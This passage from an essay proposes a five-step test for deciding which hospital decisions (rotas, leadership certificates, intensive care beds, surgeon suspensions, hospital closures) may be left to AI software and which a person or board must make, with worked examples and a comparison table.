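The WMA's guidance on data is also relevant to the assessment of leaders. Hospital AI systems can record a doctor's keystrokes, voice and prescribing. The WMA says that nobody may repurpose these data to penalise clinicians, and that any use for administrative oversight needs a separate ethical review and consent. A hospital that added a medical director's prescribing records to her leadership score without telling her would be ignoring this guidance, which is not law.

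The FSMB is more open to the use of software by bodies that judge doctors. Its 2024 policy recommends pilots in which AI helps medical boards make decisions.

### A test for reserved decisions

A hospital or college can turn these disputes into a test, though nobody seems to have tried this one. It should first separate choosing a rule from applying it. Deciding which patients intensive care should favour is a different decision from deciding who gets the next bed tonight, and the hospital should put each through the test.

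1. **Conflict of values.** Does the decision set some people's interests against others' in a way that no agreed rule settles? If so, a person or board must make it.
2. **Severity and reversibility.** Could a mistake do serious harm before anyone could put it right? If not, software may decide, while a person checks samples and hears complaints.
3. **Measurability of error.** If a mistake could do serious harm, has someone counted the errors that software and people make on the same kind of case, and found that the software does better? If not, a person must decide.
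4. **Right to reasons.** If the software does better, will someone lose a post, a qualification or treatment? A person must then make each decision that goes against them, and explain it.
5. **Time.** If steps 3 or 4 require a person but there is no time for a real review of each case, someone must choose a rule in advance, with a named person on duty who can stop its use and another who will explain the results. The rule may rely on software only if the software passed step 3. Otherwise it should be simple enough for staff to apply by hand.

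In step 4, the person may give the software's advice a lot of weight, and might follow it unless she has information the software lacks, such as a blood result that arrived on paper. The hospital can then compare outcomes when she follows the advice with outcomes when she departs from it, and give her less freedom if her departures do harm. The earlier examples of human review showed that a reviewer can add more errors than she removes.

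### Five decisions

| Decision | Reasons view | Outcomes view | Delegation view | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft next month's rota | Software | Software, if it covers shifts better | Software | Software |
| Refuse a leadership certificate that hospitals require | Examiner | Whoever judges competence better, which nobody knows yet | Software, if the college can stop it and will answer for it | Examiner |
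| Give out the next intensive care bed | Doctor | Software, if it saves more lives | Software, within limits that the board chose | Doctor, if she has time for a real review |
| Suspend a surgeon | Chief medical officer | Whoever makes fewer harmful errors, which is hard to measure | Software, for a short pause that a person can lift | Chief medical officer |
| Close a hospital | Board | No reason to replace the board without evidence | Board, because nobody can stop a closure once staff have left | Board |

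The rota is an easy case once staff and managers have agreed how to share nights and Christmas. A manager can count unfilled shifts and missed rest periods and correct them before the month begins. A nurse who has to work three weekends in a row can complain to the manager and get an answer.

Whether a person must decide who gets the certificate depends on how hospitals use it. If they appoint only certified leaders, a person must decide, because a wrong refusal can end a career, the college has no evidence that software judges competence better than examiners do, and it has plenty of time to make the decision. If the certificate is optional and the candidate can try again in three months, a mistake matters less, so step 2 would let software decide. NCCA's rules would still require a person to lead the review of a failure.

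In intensive care, the board must first choose whether to save the most lives, save the most years of life or give everyone an equal chance. It would still have to make that choice if forecasts of survival were more accurate. A mistake in allocating a bed can be fatal, and the hospital can count only some of its mistakes, because it sees what happens to the patients it admits but rarely learns whether those it refused would have survived with a bed.

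Suppose a large trial showed that software alone saves four more lives per 100 beds than doctors alone. Suppose also that when a doctor makes the final decision with the software's advice, her departures from that advice lose one of those four lives. Someone who holds the reasons view has to say why getting an explanation justifies losing that life, and someone who holds the outcomes view has to say what the hospital should tell the families it turns away. Under the test, some loss of life is acceptable for the sake of reasons, but not an unlimited amount, so the hospital should keep measuring the effects of the doctor's departures from the advice.

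The doctor has twenty recommendations to check in an hour, which leaves three minutes for each, so her review adds little. Step 5 then applies. If the software has not been through a convincing trial, the hospital should use a simple rule that it published before the winter and that the executive on duty can suspend.

Suspending a surgeon is urgent if his patients are in danger, but 8 deaths where the model predicted 4 can be bad luck. He also deserves to hear the reasons for a suspension from someone he can argue with. The delegation view suggests a useful compromise in which software could postpone his non-urgent operations overnight, and the chief medical officer could review the deaths in the morning and decide whether to suspend him. A one-night pause does limited harm, but a six-month suspension could ruin his reputation even if an inquiry later cleared him.

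Under the first step, the board should decide whether to close a hospital, because the people who lose a nearby emergency department are often not the ones who benefit. The later steps lead to the same conclusion, because staff leave and don't come back, a single closure provides almost no data about errors, and the board usually has months to explain its decision in public.

All three views leave the decision about the closure to the board. If studies of many closures showed that software chose better than boards, someone who holds the outcomes view would want to let it choose, but on the reasons view the board would still have to decide.

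NHS trusts already keep a formal list of the decisions that only the board may make and those it delegates to executives. A trust could add to that list the decisions it lets software make, the person who can stop each system, and the date when someone will next repeat the third step of the test.
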